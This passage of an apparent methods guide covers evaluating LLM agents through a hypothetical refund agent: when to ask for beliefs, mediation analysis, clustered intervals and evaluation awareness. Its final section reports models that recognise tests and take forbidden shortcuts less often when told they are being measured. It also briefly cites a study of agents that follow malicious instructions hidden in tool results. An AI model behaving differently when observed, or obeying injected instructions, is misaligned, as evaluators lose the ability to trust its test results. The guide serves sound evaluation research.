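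### When to ask for the belief

Economists who study games have long worried that asking people what they believe changes what they do next. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, had pairs of students play the same game 36 times. One player in each pair could win $3.80 with one move but only $0.20 with the other, depending on the partner's move. Before each round, some players stated the probability of the partner's next move and earned up to ten cents for accuracy. Others guessed the move without payment, and a third group answered no questions.

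In the version published in 2009, Rutström and Wilcox report that the paid question changed how people played, but only in the early rounds and only for the players with the unequal prizes. The simpler question had no such effect. They suspect that a large prize attracts a player more or less automatically, and that estimating a probability makes the player think about the partner instead. If so, a belief question matters most when a player's first inclination differs from their considered judgement.

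Payment also mattered in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments* (Gächter and Renner, 2010), where players repeatedly decided how much to give to a common pool. They tended to give more when they were paid for accurate beliefs than when they were asked about their beliefs without pay or not asked at all. Other studies have found that asking had no effect, but Rutström and Wilcox note that some of those studies may have been too small to detect one.

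Rewarding accuracy can also encourage deliberately bad decisions. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) considers an experimenter who asks people how likely it is that their own decision was right. A person can sometimes earn more by choosing badly and then correctly reporting low confidence. Telling the refund agent that both its refund and its forecast will be scored could create the same incentive. The evaluator can avoid this by asking about the charge instead of the decision, because no action makes the charge easier to predict.

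Language models' earlier answers stay in the context window, although the models have no first inclination in the sense that a student tempted by $3.80 does. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that placing a "yes" or "no" in a model's previous turn shifted its answer to a different question that followed. If the refund agent has just answered a question by writing that C2 is a duplicate, that answer becomes input to its next decision, and the agent may issue a refund that it would not have issued without the question.

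An evaluator can measure this effect directly. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) studied agents that had to state a plan early in a task. It replayed the same trajectory with the request and the plan cut out, and compared the model's internal states in the two versions. For the refund agent, an evaluator would only need to include the belief question in a random half of the runs and compare how often the agent issues a refund with and without it.

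The alternative is to ask the model what it believes in a fresh conversation, as Yamin and colleagues did, but its reasoning there may lead to a different belief.

The compromise is to copy the run just before the action and question the model in the copy. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), a study of agents that follow malicious instructions hidden in tool results, makes such copies without access to a model's internals. It replays the recorded tool calls up to the chosen step to restore the state of the simulated environment, checks that the rebuilt prompt matches the logged one byte for byte, and then lets the model continue from there several times.

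An agent usually reasons before each tool call, so "just before the action" could mean before or after that reasoning. A copy taken at the start of the step lacks the reasoning that leads to the refund. In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues found that an agent's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. Even when the agent gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance that its preference would change again. A copy taken at the end includes the reasoning, but by then the agent has already settled on the refund and may fit its report to that choice. Asking separate copies at both points would show whether the belief changed during the reasoning.

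The wording of the question can matter as much as its timing. *Ask WhAI* (2025) paused a simulated medical case at set points and, outside the main conversation, questioned the agents playing doctors. An agent moved towards accepting a disputed diagnosis sooner when the researchers first asked it for a list of ten diagnoses than when they asked for its view directly. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, put the same 48 questions to models in five equivalent formats. The share of answers in favour of acting varied by 4 percentage points across formats for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 53 for GPT-OSS-20B. An evaluator who uses a single format for the refund agent could therefore mistake an effect of the format for a belief. *DelegationBench* recommends varying the order of the options and reporting how much the results change with the format.

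### How much of the record's effect passes through belief

Suppose the agent refunds C2 much more often when the order numbers match than when they differ. The record has affected the action, perhaps by changing what the agent believes about C2. It may also have had an effect that bypasses this belief. For example, the words "eligible for a refund" in the record might prompt a refund whether or not the agent thinks C2 is a duplicate. Mediation analysis divides the total effect into a part that passes through belief and a remainder:

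total effect = s × g + c

Here s is how much a matching order number raises the agent's belief, g is how much the refund rate rises for each unit of belief, and c is how much the match changes the refund rate when belief stays fixed.

Take an agent with an average belief of 0.8 when the numbers match and 0.2 when they differ, so s is 0.6. Suppose it refunds with a probability equal to its belief, so g is 1 and c is 0. Its refund rate is then 80% in one version and 20% in the other, and the whole difference of 0.6 passes through belief. (These numbers are invented too.)

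An evaluator who knew the agent's real beliefs could recover this result by comparing runs with the same version of the record and estimating g from how much more often the agent refunds when its belief is higher. In practice the evaluator has only the agent's reports. Two runs with the same belief may produce reports of 0.7 and 0.9, but the agent is no more likely to issue a refund in the second. The refund rate therefore rises less steeply with the report than with the belief, so the estimate of g is too small and the missing part of the effect is counted in the remainder.

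The size of the error depends on the reliability of the reports:

λ = V / (V + N/k)

V is the variance of the real beliefs among runs with the same version, N is the variance of the noise in one report, and k is the number of reports the evaluator averages for each run. The estimate of the part through belief is s × g × λ, and the estimate of the remainder is c + s × g × (1 − λ).

Let the beliefs and the noise both have a standard deviation of 0.1. For the noise, that is about the variation that Yamin and colleagues found when they repeated a question. The evaluator would then get:

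| Reports averaged per run | Effect through belief | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| True values | 0.60 | 0.00 |

When each run has only one report, half of the record's effect appears to bypass the agent's belief, although none of it does. The same problem weakens the sufficiency test.

The reports in each average have to come from copies of one run. Averaging over fresh conversations would also remove the differences between lines of reasoning, and those differences still affect the refund in the run the evaluator wants to explain. Averaging cannot correct a consistent distortion, such as when an agent reports "0.9" for every belief above one half.

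Even with accurate reports, the estimate of g could be too large, because the evaluator controls which version of the record each run contains but not what the agent believes. An insistent customer might raise the agent's belief that C2 is a duplicate and separately make it more likely to issue refunds. Runs with higher beliefs would then have more refunds partly because of the customer's tone. The noise biases the estimate in the opposite direction, but the evaluator cannot assume that the two errors cancel.

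Economists sometimes deal with this by finding an instrumental variable, something that changes a person's belief and affects the action only through that belief. Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2010), in *Beliefs and Actions in the Trust Game*, created such variables to estimate how beliefs affect what people do in a game about trusting a partner with money. An instrumental variable is hard to find for the refund agent. Telling it the true probability may not work, because in the medical tasks this also made the models less inclined to defer. A more modest approach is to edit the suspected shortcut. If changing only the note about eligibility changes the refund rate but not the reported belief, the note probably affects refunds independently of belief.

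### Missing evidence, repeated runs and unreadable answers

The belief question and the set of actions both need an option for saying that the evidence is insufficient. Without it, the withdrawal version forces the agent to guess, as the single-cell questions did. The evaluator should judge this answer against what the agent had seen. If agent B never opens the record and reports that it cannot classify C2, its belief is reasonable and the error is in its search. An agent that gives the same answer after seeing both order numbers has failed to draw a conclusion. Agents may also use the option too rarely, since models often treat an uninformative result as evidence.

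One run per case cannot separate an agent that always fails on gift cards from one that fails now and then on everything. Repeated runs can, but they do not multiply the evidence as much as their number suggests. Suppose agent A runs five times on each of the 100 intact cases and succeeds in 300 of the 500 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval around its 60% would be about 56% to 64%. But runs of the same case tend to turn out alike. For m runs per case and a correlation of ρ between them, the runs are worth

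n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where n is the total number of runs. With a correlation of 0.5, the 500 runs are worth 167, and the interval widens to between 53% and 67%. More runs would help only a little, since no number of runs on these 100 cases could be worth more than 200 independent ones. Adding new cases is usually the better use of money.

To get the right interval, the evaluator can draw 100 cases at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keep every run and version of each case drawn. The evaluator repeats the draw a few thousand times, recalculates the rate each time, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Gogleva and colleagues grouped their sessions by organism in this way. On the 14 organisms where only one fault fitted the starting traits, the seven models diagnosed the fault correctly in 31% of 98 sessions, with an interval from 16% to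 46%. Treating the sessions as independent would have given roughly 22% to 40%.

Software can read a refund call without ambiguity, but it has to extract beliefs from text, and it can't interpret some answers. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which they could read all 16 of a model's answers. That left every case for GPT-5.6 Terra but only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. *DelegationBench* could assign 1,310 of 1,440 open-ended answers to a decision. Dropping the rest is another form of selection, because a model may give muddled answers to the cases that are hardest for it. Suppose an evaluator can read 90 of an agent's 100 conclusions, and 80 of them are correct. The usual calculation drops the other 10 and gives 89%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, and the evaluator can report that range.

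### Whether the results carry over to real use

An agent may recognise the invented shop as a test and behave differently in a real one. Claude Mythos 5.2's system card, Anthropic's safety report for the model, describes signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. But the card gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changes, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A small experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) suggests that the change can be large. Adding a line that told the agent that the environment measures its behaviour reduced the share of runs with a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only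 from 57% to 53% for its predecessor. An evaluator of the refund agent could run matched versions that look more and less like a test. If the agent behaved differently between them, that would be a warning that its test results may not hold in a real shop. If both versions look artificial, though, the agent could behave the same in each and still act differently in a real shop.

### What to report for each stage

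- **Source:** how often the agent opened the decisive record before acting, and how often its conclusion changed after a null edit, a withdrawal and a flip.
- **Belief:** the exact question, the moment of asking, the number of copies, the share of unreadable answers, and accuracy both in complete runs and with the evidence supplied.
- **Action:** the available options and stated costs, success both in complete runs and with the correct conclusion supplied, and the number of correct actions that skipped an earlier stage.
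- **Every stage:** the model and harness, the number of cases behind each rate, and an interval that groups runs by case.
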